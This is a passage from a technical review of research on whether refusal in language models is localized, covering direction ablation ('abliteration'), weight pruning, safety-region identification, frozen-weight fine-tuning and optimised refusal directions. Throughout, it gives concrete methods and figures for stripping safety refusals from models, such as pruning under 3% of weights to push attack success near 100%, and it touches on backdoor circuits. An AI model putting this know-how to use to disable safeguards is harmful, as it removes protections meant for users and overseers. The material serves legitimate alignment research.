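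ROME may be too effective for this to be a fair test. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer but the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. In these experiments the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2%.

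They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. Because layers add information to a shared stream, an edit in one layer can override what the model has gathered elsewhere. On this view, causal tracing may well be right about where a fact is stored, but a successful edit does not confirm it, because an edit can change the model's output from a layer that does not store the fact.

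Removing refusal resembles editing facts in that researchers change the weights, see the intended change in behaviour, and are tempted to conclude that they changed the place where the behaviour is located. The results for facts show that this conclusion can be wrong even when the edit is confined to a single layer. The refusal edit changes every layer, so it does not even identify a specific location.

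The cases also differ because ROME mostly inserts new information, which can override the old, while ablation only removes something. If removing a direction stops refusal and removing random directions does not, the refusal signal very probably passed along that direction. Ablation is therefore better evidence about the route refusal takes through the activations than a successful ROME edit is about where a fact is stored. Hase and colleagues also caution that their results may not extend to larger models or to other kinds of knowledge, and refusal is a tendency rather than a fact. Their study shows that a successful edit is poor evidence that refusal is localized, but it doesn't show that refusal is spread across the network.

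A later experiment is closer to the refusal case because it edits activations to change a general behaviour. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make a 7-billion-parameter chat model more truthful by editing activations at its attention heads, the units that operate in parallel within each attention layer. Following an earlier study, they trained simple classifiers to find the 16 heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a difference-in-means direction at those heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads usually had no noticeable effect. By ordinary standards, this suggested that truthfulness was located in the selected heads.

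Wang and Veitch then replaced the standard edit with the best one they could find for each set of heads, by training the edit on pairs of true and false answers. The selected heads now did about as well as training the attention outputs throughout the model, but the random heads often did too. They also tested 24 heads one at a time and found five that were just as effective on their own, none of which the classifiers would have picked. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit gives "little to no evidence" that its location encodes the behaviour, and they list the refusal study among the many studies that follow this general pattern of reasoning.

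Wang and Veitch's original comparison with random heads looked decisive, but it turned out to reflect the weakness of the edit more than anything special about the heads. This is a reason for caution in reading the random-direction controls in the refusal experiments. Those controls still show that the choice of direction affects ablation, which is all that activation-level separability requires, but not that the refusal direction is the only place where an intervention could control refusal. A trained edit can impose a behaviour the model was not about to produce, which ablation cannot do, so this caution about location applies more directly to adding a direction than to removing one.

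### Who makes the stronger claim

The researchers who discovered the refusal direction did not claim to have found the weights responsible for refusal. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, their April 2024 post previewing the work, explains that they first looked for a "refusal circuit" of particular neurons and attention heads. They found its rough outlines but learned little from them, and turned to directions instead. They still did not know how the model computes the direction from a harmful request or turns it into a written refusal.

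A footnote to the post gives some reason to doubt the parameter-level reading. It cites research suggesting that fine-tuning, the later training in which chat models learn to refuse, adjusts existing circuits or nudges activations towards regions that produce the desired behaviour, rather than creating new circuits. The team thought this might explain why they had made little progress in finding a refusal circuit.

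Other papers use stronger language. *EvalSafetyGap* titles one section "Refusal circuits are modular and suppressible", though the text is more careful and grants that finding localised components would not make safety as a whole "merely an appended filter". *Turning the Spell Around* (2025), which proposes a way to strengthen refusal, says researchers can "localize" refusal to a few linear features. Features are patterns in activations, so this is a claim about activations, but a reader could easily take "localize" to mean a place in the network.

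Explicit claims about weights come mostly from research on protecting safety training. Fine-tuning a chat model often makes it less safe, even when the new training data is harmless. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) describe a growing body of work suggesting that safety training corresponds to identifiable directions in weight space. If safety had its own directions, a developer could remove whatever interfered with them from each new round of training, so that the model learned its new task and stayed safe. Ponkshe and colleagues' own tests on five models gave evidence against safety having its own directions.

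*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) makes the best recent case for a parameter-level reading, using hybrid models instead of ablation. These models combine weights from a safety-trained model with weights from a counterpart. Across two pairs of models and four sets of tests, transferring the MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal of malicious requests as transferring the attention weights. Transferring a selected subset of the MLP weights balanced safety and usefulness better than transferring all of them. The paper concludes that safety alignment is "localized" in the weights.

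This is the right kind of evidence, because it comes from moving weights and seeing what changes. It shows that some weights matter more to refusal than others, but not that they matter only to refusal, and parameter-level separability requires both. MLPs also hold most of the weights in a typical transformer, so replacing them should have a larger effect on almost any behaviour. In the experiments, adding more blocks from the safety-trained model sometimes reduced refusal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each block contains its own share of safety. The paper calls alignment "interaction-sensitive" as well as localised.

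### Why the overreading is tempting

Part of the explanation is that erasing a direction from the activations is exactly the same as editing the weights, which makes it easy to conclude that refusal is in the weights that were edited.

The vocabulary makes that step easier to take. People who share models with the refusal direction removed call the weight edit "abliteration" and often describe it as surgical, which implies that refusal has a particular location. Some who use the word don't believe this. *Willing but Unable* (2026) calls the edit surgical because it removes refusal but leaves the ability to write code, yet also says that both abilities are "computed by overlapping subsets of the same neural network". Together, these statements mean that the abilities are separable in the model's activations but not in its parameters. That position is coherent, but "surgical" conveys only the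 separability.

A weight edit can change a model in ways that do not affect its average benchmark score. Matching scores before and after the edit therefore do not show that it changed only refusal, although they add to that impression.

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for changes of this sort by comparing two models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B, with publicly shared versions from which someone had removed the refusal direction. Each of the four models predicted whether the share prices of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall over the next week. They did this five times for each of 18 weeks, making 21,600 predictions in total. There is no need to refuse such requests, and the original models never did.

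The edited models were more optimistic about the market. Given identical information, the edited Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often. Stated confidence fell very slightly in Gemma and rose by 0.109 on a scale from 0 to 1 in Qwen. Both versions of Qwen followed the instructions about equally well, so general damage is unlikely to explain the changes in that model. None of the four models showed any skill at predicting the market, so a test that counted only correct answers would have been unlikely to detect the shift toward optimism.

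The study has important gaps. Fafuła did not compare the edited models with versions edited along random directions. Nguyen and colleagues' experiments suggest that random ablations can also change behaviour without affecting benchmark scores, so the optimism may not be specific to removing refusal. Fafuła also used models that someone else had edited, and had to discard and repeat one set of predictions because the edited Gemma had received a garbled prompt. Of the three preregistered predictions, only the one about optimism was confirmed as planned.

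Even so, these models changed how they handled a task that involved no refusals. If removing the direction caused that change, the original models were using it for more than refusing, and the pattern the edit subtracts from the weights does not belong to refusal alone. The models would not have lost an ability, since the originals could not predict share prices either, and a defender of separate weights could say that a model does not need the direction to be optimistic about the stock market.

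## Tests for safety-specific regions in the weights

Researchers have to search a model's weights to find out whether any are specific to refusal. They usually look for a *safety region*, a set of weights, neurons, layers or weight-space directions that is specific to safety. Another reason to look for one is that a developer who knew where it was could try to protect it during fine-tuning.

### Subtracting one set of weights from another

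In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) made the strongest early case for a safety region. They studied the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat models. Because a weight that matters for refusing may also matter for everything else, they scored every weight twice, once for safety and once for general ability, which they called "utility". They then selected the weights that scored high for safety but not for utility.

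Their main score estimates how much the model's loss would change if someone set a single weight w to zero:

importance = |w × ∂L/∂w|

The derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss L changes with w. Setting w to zero changes it by its full value, so the product approximates the resulting change in loss. The safety score averages this quantity over harmful requests paired with refusals, and the utility score averages it over ordinary instructions paired with answers. A weight of 0.5 with a derivative of 0.2 on refusals and 0.01 on ordinary answers scores 0.1 for safety and 0.005 for utility, so it would probably count as safety-specific. If the derivative on ordinary answers were 0.3, the weight would matter just as much for refusing, but the subtraction would probably exclude it. (Wei and colleagues call these units "neurons", but each is a single entry in a weight matrix.)

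Removing fewer than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate to nearly 100% in all three test conditions, two of which simulated an attacker. Average accuracy on six tests of science, reading and common sense stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 for the original model.

Wei and colleagues also divided each weight matrix into ranks, which are simple pieces that add up to the matrix. Each rank produces output along only one direction. The refusal edit subtracts one such piece, r rᵀW. Wei and colleagues found the ranks that mattered most for refusals and removed only the part of them at right angles to the ranks that mattered most for general use. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%, severely weakened refusal. One such edit raised the attack success rate under ordinary use to 71% and left average accuracy at 0.58.

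On its face, this is what parameter-level separability predicts. The rank result is the stronger evidence of the two, because a model whose accuracy falls to 0.5 has lost almost two-fifths of its advantage over guessing. Three of the six tests offer two possible answers and the other three usually offer four, so guessing would score about 0.375, and the original model scored only about 0.2 above that.

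The measure of safety is also crude. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the response lacked the usual refusal phrases, so a model too damaged to write a coherent refusal would be scored the same as one that had lost only its safety. They also tried many cut-offs for the two sets of weights and reported the best trade-offs. This is a fair way to show that a selective edit exists, but it doesn't show how entangled safety and utility typically are.

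### The most important safety weights

Two less often quoted results from the same study point towards entanglement. In the first, Wei and colleagues skipped the subtraction and removed the weights with the highest safety scores. The 7-billion-parameter model stopped refusing, but its accuracy also fell to about 0.35. Removing only the top safety rank cut accuracy from 0.58 to 0.38. Accuracies of 0.35 and 0.38 are roughly what guessing would achieve.

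The weights that matter most for refusal are therefore also essential to the model's other abilities. The 3% that remain after the subtraction also contribute to refusal, but the subtraction excludes the most important shared weights.

Removing the top safety rank can ruin a model, yet the refusal edit also subtracts one rank from each matrix it changes and barely lowers benchmark scores. The choice of direction likely explains the difference. The top safety rank captures whatever a layer produces most strongly while the model writes refusals, which can be quite different from the signal that determines refusal. Much of what it captures is probably necessary for writing anything. The refusal edit uses a difference-in-means direction, which leaves out much of what harmful and harmless requests have in common.

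Wei and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the activations of each attention head. In the smaller model, the classifiers for more than half of the 1,024 heads distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But removing the heads with the most accurate classifiers separated safety from utility less well than removing the weights left by the subtraction. Many parts of the model seem to contain information about harm, including parts that do little to produce refusals.

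### Freezing the weights

The other less quoted result is about protecting safety during further training. If a small region were responsible for safety, freezing its weights might be expected to keep the model safe. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on harmless instructions while freezing different fractions of the weights, starting with those that scored highest for safety.

| Weights frozen | Attack success after 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
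|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped preserve safety when there were only ten examples. With 100 examples, freezing two-thirds of the model barely slowed the loss of safety, even though that is far too much of the model to count as a safety region.

This suggests that developers can't rely on freezing weights to protect safety, but it is weaker evidence against separate safety weights than it seems. A region could be used only for safety and still fail to guarantee it, because training can work around that region. In a network with a dedicated refusal unit, like network B in the earlier example, training could leave the unit unchanged and cancel its signal through a new connection elsewhere. Wei and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the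 original safety mechanism.

### Whether different datasets lead to the same region

If a safety region is a real feature of a model, the researchers' choice of harmful requests should make little difference to where they find it. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this. They propose three criteria for a safety region:

- *Reliability*: changing the region changes how safely the model behaves.
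- *Locality*: changing it leaves the model's other abilities alone.
- *Convergent identifiability*: different safety datasets lead to the same region.

Earlier studies had mostly checked the first two criteria to some extent. Li and colleagues examined the third for four published methods. The method of Wei and colleagues scores weights with either SNIP, the loss-based score described above, or Wanda, which multiplies a weight's size by the size of the activations that reach it. SafeNeuron looks for whole rows or columns of weight matrices, and SafeLayer looks for a run of consecutive layers. NLSR looks for weights within LoRA matrices, which are small additions that developers train instead of changing the original weights.

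For the first three methods, Li and colleagues identified a region separately with each of ten datasets. One was the dataset from the original study, and they sampled the other nine from a public collection of harmful questions. They then calculated the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of weights that appear in all ten regions divided by the number that appear in at least one:

IoU = |R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ R₁₀| / |R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ R₁₀|

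The result is 1 if the regions are identical and 0 if no weight belongs to all of them. Li and colleagues recalculated it after removing from each region any weights the same method identified as important for utility. The ranges in the table come from different cut-offs for how many weights to include.

| Method | Model | IoU of safety regions | IoU without utility weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Llama-2 7B | 0.29–0.42 | 0.17–0.24 |
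| Wanda | Llama-2 7B | 0.57–0.72 | 0.27–0.35 |
| SafeNeuron | Llama-2 7B | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| SafeNeuron | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| NLSR | Llama-3 8B | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| NLSR | Mistral 7B | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Li and colleagues describe most of the first set of overlaps as low to moderate. But IoU across ten regions can be low even when the regions share most of their weights, because a weight missing from just one region is excluded from the intersection but still counted in the union. Suppose each region has 100 weights, of which 80 appear in all ten regions and 20 appear in no other. The intersection is 80, the union is 80 + 10 × 20 = 280, and the IoU is only 0.29, even though 80% of each region is common to all ten. If the weights outside this common core partly overlap, an IoU of 0.29 implies a smaller core, but never less than 29% of each region.

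For comparison, ten random selections of 1% of a model's weights would almost certainly have no weight in common. Except for NLSR on Mistral, the methods clearly find something repeatable.

The drop in overlap after excluding utility weights is much stronger evidence against a safety region. It means that the weights the ten regions share are disproportionately ones the model also uses for ordinary work. Wei and colleagues needed to exclude utility weights to make their region specific to safety, but doing so also makes the region depend more on the choice of data.

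Even apparent agreement between datasets can mislead. Using SafeNeuron on Llama-3 8B, Li and colleagues added one dataset at a time and measured how much the overlap between regions shrank. When they started with the original study's dataset, adding the last of the others reduced the overlap by only 3.3%, which made the regions appear to converge on a stable core. When they added the original dataset last, it reduced the overlap by 23.7%. The other nine datasets came from the same collection and were nearly identical in meaning, so their regions agreed mostly because the data were similar.

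Li and colleagues also built datasets that each covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs, cybercrime or human trafficking. For SNIP and Wanda, regions overlapped more when their topics were closer in meaning (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77). These methods may therefore pick out weights that help the model process a particular topic, as well as any that help it refuse. For SafeNeuron the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28, so topic explains much less of the variation in its regions.

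SafeLayer produced a mixed result. Its first stage identifies layers where the activations on harmful and harmless questions begin to diverge, and these were in the same middle part of each model for all ten harmful datasets. The second stage is meant to locate the exact boundaries by strengthening or weakening candidate layers and counting how often the model refuses harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the published counts, though they did not have the original evaluation code. In Llama-2 7B, which has 32 layers, the upper boundary could have been layer 16, 20, 24 or 29, so the test did not locate it precisely.

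Convergent identifiability is a sensible requirement for protecting a safety region, because the protection has to work for harms that were not in the data. But it is too strict as a test of separability. A model might use some weights only to refuse requests about drugs and others only to refuse requests about cybercrime. Datasets on the two topics would then yield different regions, but refusal would still depend on weights that other abilities do not need.

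Two regions with few weights in common might also have the same effect on behaviour. The grammar circuits that Hanna and colleagues studied, for example, shared few weights but could still perform one another's tasks. Li and colleagues compared which weights the safety regions contained, and left the relationship between this overlap and the model's safety to future work.

### Projecting new training onto alignment directions

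Ponkshe and colleagues looked at changes in the weights instead of the weights themselves. Let W₀ be the weights of a base model and W_A the weights of the same model after its developers have aligned it. The difference between them is the alignment update:

Δ_A = W_A − W₀

Singular value decomposition splits this update to each matrix into directions, ranked by how much of the change each accounts for. The leading directions form an "alignment subspace". If safety has its own directions in weight space, this is a natural place to look for them.

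The researchers then fine-tuned the aligned model on new data, which produced a second update, Δ_T. With P as the projection onto the alignment subspace, they could split the second update into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it:

Δ_T = PΔ_T + (I − P)Δ_T

Adding only one part to the aligned model showed what that part of the training did. The tests covered five models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The useful training used 20,000 maths problems, and the harmful training used 4,000 unsafe exchanges.

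The subspace did not contain more of the harmful update than of the maths update, although it would be expected to if it were specific to safety. For both updates, the share inside the subspace grew in proportion to the number of directions included and was about the same as for randomly chosen subspaces.

Training along the leading directions nevertheless had a larger effect. The next table compares the leading half of the directions with a random half from the same alignment update. Each figure, inferred from the published scores, is the share of the full update's effect that remained when the researchers kept only that half.

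| Model | Maths, random half | Maths, leading half | Harmfulness, random half | Harmfulness, leading half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 43% | 52% | 45% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 57% | 43% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 36% | 22% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 29% | 28% | 44% |
| Llama-2 7B | 50% | 60% | 21% | 52% |

In every model, the leading half preserved more of both the maths training and the harmful training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that models are sensitive to any kind of change along these directions. All training, including alignment training, uses them because they are effective.

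They also say that the leading directions amplify helpful and harmful behaviour equally, but the numbers support this less clearly. In four of the five models, choosing the leading half made more difference to harmful learning than to maths. The gap was largest in Llama-2 7B, where the choice made a difference of 31 percentage points to harmful learning and 10 to maths. This is poor evidence for directions specific to safety, because the maths scores have only two decimal places and the two scales measure different things. But there could still be a subspace that is somewhat more important for safety than for maths.

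The next experiment was closer to what a developer would want to do. The researchers fine-tuned models on 80% maths problems and 20% harmful exchanges, then removed the part of the update inside the alignment subspace. Harmfulness and maths ability declined together, whereas a useful filter would have reduced only harmfulness. Removing the leading directions reduced maths ability more than removing random ones did, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate, so the targeted filter was worse than an arbitrary one. MMLU scores hardly changed in the two models checked, which suggests that general damage to the models did not cause the declines.

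An alignment update, however, includes everything that developers did to turn a text predictor into an assistant, not just safety training, so we should expect it to matter for maths. To address this, Ponkshe and colleagues also trained base models only on safe answers and repeated the tests with that update. But this training barely made the models safe, so the update is a poor place to look for directions specific to safety. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama-2 7B's score fell from 4.27 to 3.54, while the developers' own chat version scored 1.74.

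The researchers also compared the updates with one another. The updates from harmful training and maths training shared the most directions, although alignment and harmful training might be expected to overlap more because they push the same behaviour in opposite ways. This may be partly because harmful and maths training started from the same aligned model and followed the same procedure. That cannot be the whole explanation, because in the models trained only on safe answers, the safety update overlapped more with the maths update than with the harmful one.

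### Overlap in activations

Ponkshe and colleagues argue that activations contain no distinct safety subspace either. This seems to contradict the 2024 ablation, in which removing one direction from the activations stopped most refusals.

They collected activations for maths prompts and for two different sets of harmful prompts. For each set, they found the leading directions that together account for a chosen share of the activations' "energy", which is their total squared size. If the columns of Q and S are the leading directions for two sets of prompts, numbering k and m, the overlap between them is

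overlap = ‖QᵀS‖² / min(k, m)

where ‖QᵀS‖² is the sum of the squared entries of QᵀS. The overlap is 0 if the two subspaces are at right angles and 1 if one lies entirely inside the other. Maths prompts and harmful prompts overlapped much more than random subspaces would, and in some cases they overlapped more than the two harmful sets did with each other.

But this measure can easily miss a direction that controls refusal. For example, activations might have only three components, a, b and r. On both harmful and maths prompts, the components vary independently, a² averages 100 and b² averages 50. r is always 2 on harmful prompts and 0 on maths prompts, and the model refuses whenever r is greater than 1.

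On harmful prompts, r contributes 4 of the 154 units of energy, or 2.6%. For both harmful and maths prompts, the directions that account for 95% of the energy are a and b, so the overlap is 1. Including all the energy leaves the overlap at 1, because the maths subspace lies inside the harmful one. Yet r alone determines whether the model refuses. Ablating it would stop every refusal and leave the maths activations unchanged.

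The overlap measure can also miss a direction that carries a lot of energy. Suppose r were 10 on harmful prompts and −10 on maths prompts. It would now be a leading direction for both, and the overlap would again be 1, even though the sign of r perfectly distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. The measure depends on which directions the activations extend along, but not on where they lie along those directions.

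High overlap therefore doesn't rule out a refusal direction. Ponkshe and colleagues agree, accepting in an appendix that researchers can find directions that strongly influence refusal in a given model. They say they are testing the stronger claim that a model has a stable, low-dimensional subspace that encodes only safety and survives further training. That claim is reasonable to test because some proposed defences depend on such a subspace, and the 2024 ablation did not establish that one exists. In the main text, however, they are less careful and conclude that "safety alignment is not linearly separable in LLMs", which the overlap measurements cannot show.

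The objection applies less to their projection experiments, because those changed the weights and measured how the models then behaved. But they ranked directions by how much alignment training had changed the weights along them, so a small change that was decisive for refusal could still rank low. The experiments are good evidence that the *largest* changes made by alignment training are not specific to safety.

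### Evidence for partial separation

Several newer studies find that safety and general ability overlap more in some parts of a model than in others. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, gave each attention head a conflict score before any safety training. The first component of the score compares two gradients, which are the changes to the head's weights that would most quickly increase the loss on safety data and on general questions:

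conflict = (1 − cos(g_safety, g_utility)) / 2

This value is 0 when improving one objective also improves the other, and 1 when improving one worsens the other. The researchers then multiplied it by a factor that is larger when switching off the head affects general ability more than refusal.

They sorted the heads by score into four equal groups, then gave three models safety training that changed only one group at a time. In each head they trained only the query matrix, which helps determine which earlier tokens the head attends to. The safety figures below are the average rates at which the models resisted harmful prompts on three benchmarks.

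| Heads trained | Llama-3.1 8B: GSM8K | Safety | Qwen2.5 7B: GSM8K | Safety | Mistral 7B: GSM8K | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4 | 67.2 | 91.0 | 57.3 | 27.8 | 50.1 |
| All | 20.8 | 90.6 | 24.2 | 88.7 | 11.6 | 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 75.7 | 94.4 | 71.4 | 78.6 | 19.4 | 66.1 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 68.8 | 91.8 | 36.2 | 77.3 | 19.0 | 70.2 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 77.2 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 81.5 | 18.8 | 65.1 |

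In Llama, training the low-conflict heads kept GSM8K at 77.2, compared with 68.8 for the high-conflict heads, and the two versions were about equally safe. The difference in Qwen was very large. If safety and general ability used all heads in the same way, it should not matter which quarter of them is trained, but in these two models it did. Mistral did not show this difference on GSM8K, but it scored 47.6 on MMLU after training on the low-conflict heads and 27.8 after training on the high-conflict ones.

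Training any of Llama's four groups of heads made the model about equally safe, with average scores between 91.3 and 94.8, and training a random quarter of the heads gave slightly better safety than training the low-conflict quarter. The results therefore do not show that safety is located in the low-conflict heads. The model could learn safety almost anywhere, but the groups differed in how much training them harmed its other abilities. The conflict score is better evidence of where general ability is easily damaged than of where safety is located.

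Llama and Qwen lost some performance in every case. Even with the low-conflict heads, Llama lost 10 points on GSM8K, and choosing those heads rather than a random quarter preserved only 1.5 points. Part of the loss after full training also seems to come from a change in how the model writes its answers. Cai and colleagues give an example in which the fully trained model answered a maths problem correctly but skipped the working, and a model that stops writing out its steps will get more problems wrong.

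The low-conflict group also depended on the data used to find it. When Cai and colleagues measured general ability with GSM8K problems instead of MMLU questions, the group with the lowest scores was no longer the best one to train. In Llama, training it left GSM8K at 63.4, compared with 83.4 for the group with the next-lowest scores. They attribute this result to switching off one head at a time. If several heads can do the same job, removing any one of them does little harm, so all of them look unimportant.

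The score that Wei and colleagues used has a similar limitation, because it estimates the effect of removing one weight while all the others stay in place. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by searching for the whole set of units at once. It attaches an on-off switch to every candidate unit and trains all the switches together. The training rewards a circuit that behaves like the full model on safety data and penalises it for every unit that stays on.

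One paper reports an alignment circuit in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B that contains 3.03% of the attention heads and 0.79% of the neurons. Removing it raised the attack success rate from 0.8% to 96.9% and preserved 92.1% of general capability. When the circuit was left unchanged during fine-tuning for helpfulness, the model retained 96.5% of its safety.

This is probably the best evidence so far for a region that meets Li and colleagues' first two criteria. Yu and colleagues go further and describe safety circuits as "structurally orthogonal" to the components for general use, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of nearly 8% of general capability. The 2024 ablation lowered the models' scores on MMLU, ARC and GSM8K by less than one point on average. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differ, but the difference is what one would expect if refusal had a fairly distinct direction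 in the activations and shared some of its units with other abilities.

The *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, similarly holds that safety training mainly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, and that only a few components are essential for that choice. The paper sorts a model's units into safety-critical, utility-critical, "complex" and redundant ones. It also reports that freezing certain safety-critical components during fine-tuning preserves safety. The project page, *Superficial SA Hypothesis*, gives the frozen share as 7.5%.

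These two successes with protecting a region conflict with the failure that Wei and colleagues reported. The studies protected different kinds of units and used different training data. The severity of the test also matters, since Wei and colleagues found that freezing looked fairly effective after 10 examples but nearly useless after 100. The successes would be more informative if freezing an equal number of arbitrary units helped less, because freezing any part of a model limits how far training can change it.

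### "No region exists" and "current methods find none"

Li and colleagues say that a well-defined safety region may not exist, or that current methods may be unable to identify it reliably. Developers should stop trying to protect such a region if there isn't one, but better methods might find it if the current ones are at fault.

Testing a method on a behaviour that researchers have put into the model themselves can help show whether the entanglement is in the model or comes from the method. Yu and colleagues did this with a backdoor, a behaviour installed by fine-tuning and set off by a particular trigger in the input. Their method found a circuit comprising 0.42% of the model, and removing it cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0.4% while preserving more than 99% of general utility. The same general approach isolated this artificial behaviour more cleanly than it isolated safety,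 which suggests that at least some of the entanglement is in the model. However, a backdoor is much simpler than safety because it links one trigger to one kind of response.

The methods may also test for the wrong kind of part. They all select either architectural units, such as weights, neurons, heads and layers, or directions that account for large changes. They could easily miss a part made of a combination of units, like the one in network A.

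Li and colleagues offer further explanations for their results. The safety mechanism may be distributed and vary with the input, a safety region may exist without a precise boundary, or other neurons may take over when researchers freeze the original ones. Some of these explanations could be tested directly. For example, if different kinds of harm have different regions, removing the region for drugs should weaken refusals about drugs and leave refusals about cybercrime mostly intact.

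The negative results are strongest as evidence against a single, stable region that any reasonable safety dataset would reveal, and much weaker against the claim that some set of weights matters more for refusal than for anything else. Wei and colleagues found an edit that greatly reduced refusal with no measurable loss of average accuracy, and neither Li and colleagues nor Ponkshe and colleagues showed that the edit lacks these effects. It is still unknown whether more sensitive tests would reveal a loss.

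The answer may also change with training. *NeuronGuard* (2026) describes a defence that repeatedly finds the neurons most important for safety and suppresses them during fine-tuning, which forces the model to spread safety over more neurons. The method has to repeat the search because the set of most important neurons soon changes. If this training works as intended, a compact safety region could disappear between one version of a model and the next.

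## Searches for further refusal directions

Researchers who searched the weights could not agree on a single safety region, while those who searched the activations found more refusal directions than the 2024 result had suggested. The extra directions might make refusal harder to remove cleanly, which would count against separability, but this depends on what they are and what else the model uses them for.

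### Optimising instead of averaging

A difference-in-means direction captures every average difference between harmful and harmless requests, including those unrelated to refusal. If the harmful requests mention crime more often, for example, the direction will partly represent crime.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, started from the other end. They wrote down what a refusal direction ought to do and let an optimiser look for a vector that does it. They required three things:

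- Ablating the direction makes the model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.
- Adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, and adding more of it makes refusal more likely.
- Ablating the direction leaves the model's responses to harmless requests as they were.

Each requirement becomes a loss, a number that grows as the vector gets further from meeting it, and the optimiser lowers a weighted sum of the three:

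L = a · L_ablation + b · L_addition + c · L_retention

The retention loss compares the model's next-word probabilities on harmless requests with and without the ablation, and is zero if they are identical. Training adjusts only the vector, in small steps that lower the total loss, and leaves the model's weights fixed. Arditi and colleagues had screened their directions for similar properties, but they could only choose among the averages they had computed, whereas an optimiser can reach any direction in the space.

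The researchers tried this on seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The optimised directions removed about as much refusal as the difference-in-means directions. On the main set of harmful requests, the two attack success rates differed by at most 2.5 percentage points in every model.

They differed in their side effects. TruthfulQA, the one benchmark on which every model in the 2024 study did worse, shows this most clearly.

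| Model | Unmodified | Difference-in-means direction ablated | Optimised direction ablated | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 | 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 61% |

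On average, the optimised directions avoided 40% of the loss. Losses on the other benchmarks were smaller to begin with. Across the seven models, the average loss fell from 0.7 points to 0.3 on MMLU, disappeared on GSM8K, where it had been 0.7, and stayed at about 0.3 on ARC. Some models were exceptions, such as Gemma 2 2B, which lost more on MMLU with the optimised direction.

So two directions can remove a similar amount of refusal from the same model with different side effects. At least part of the TruthfulQA loss must therefore come from the particular direction removed, and a mechanism shared by refusing and correcting falsehoods can't explain all of it. Candidate difference-in-means directions also vary a great deal. In Qwen2.5 7B, only one of them could both induce refusal and pass the check for side effects.

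The remaining 60% of the loss might reflect real sharing between refusal and truthfulness, or a still better direction might avoid more of it. The retention loss used everyday instructions, so it did not specifically penalise damage to the model's ability to correct popular falsehoods.

In Qwen2.5 3B, Wollschläger and colleagues also varied the weight on the retention loss. Increasing it reduced the damage to benchmark scores while barely weakening the ablation's effect on refusal, but past a certain point that effect collapsed. This comes closer to measuring entanglement than any single before-and-after comparison, because it shows how little damage an experimenter can do while removing refusal. The result covers only one model, though, and the collapse doesn't prove that no cleaner direction exists. When the retention loss dominates, the optimiser may fail to find a direction that changes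 refusal.

### Concept cones

The same method can search for several directions at once. Let b₁ to b_N be directions at right angles to one another. The set of all their non-negative combinations is a cone:

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one λ above zero

In two dimensions, this set is the quarter of the plane between b₁ and b₂. The λs can't be negative because subtracting a direction that induces refusal when added tends to suppress refusal, so positive and negative amounts could cancel out. Wollschläger and colleagues call the set a concept cone if every direction in it, not just the N directions at its edges, meets the requirements for a refusal direction.

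To check this, they drew 256 directions at random from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They report cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, but performance fell as the dimension grew, and it fell most for the weakest directions in each cone. Gemma 2 2B showed a marked drop at five dimensions. In the Qwen2.5 family, the drop began at fewer dimensions in smaller models, perhaps because their residual streams have fewer dimensions (1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model against 5,120 in the 14-billion one). Nearly all directions in the Qwen2.5 cones could still induce refusal when added, which seems to be easier than removing it.

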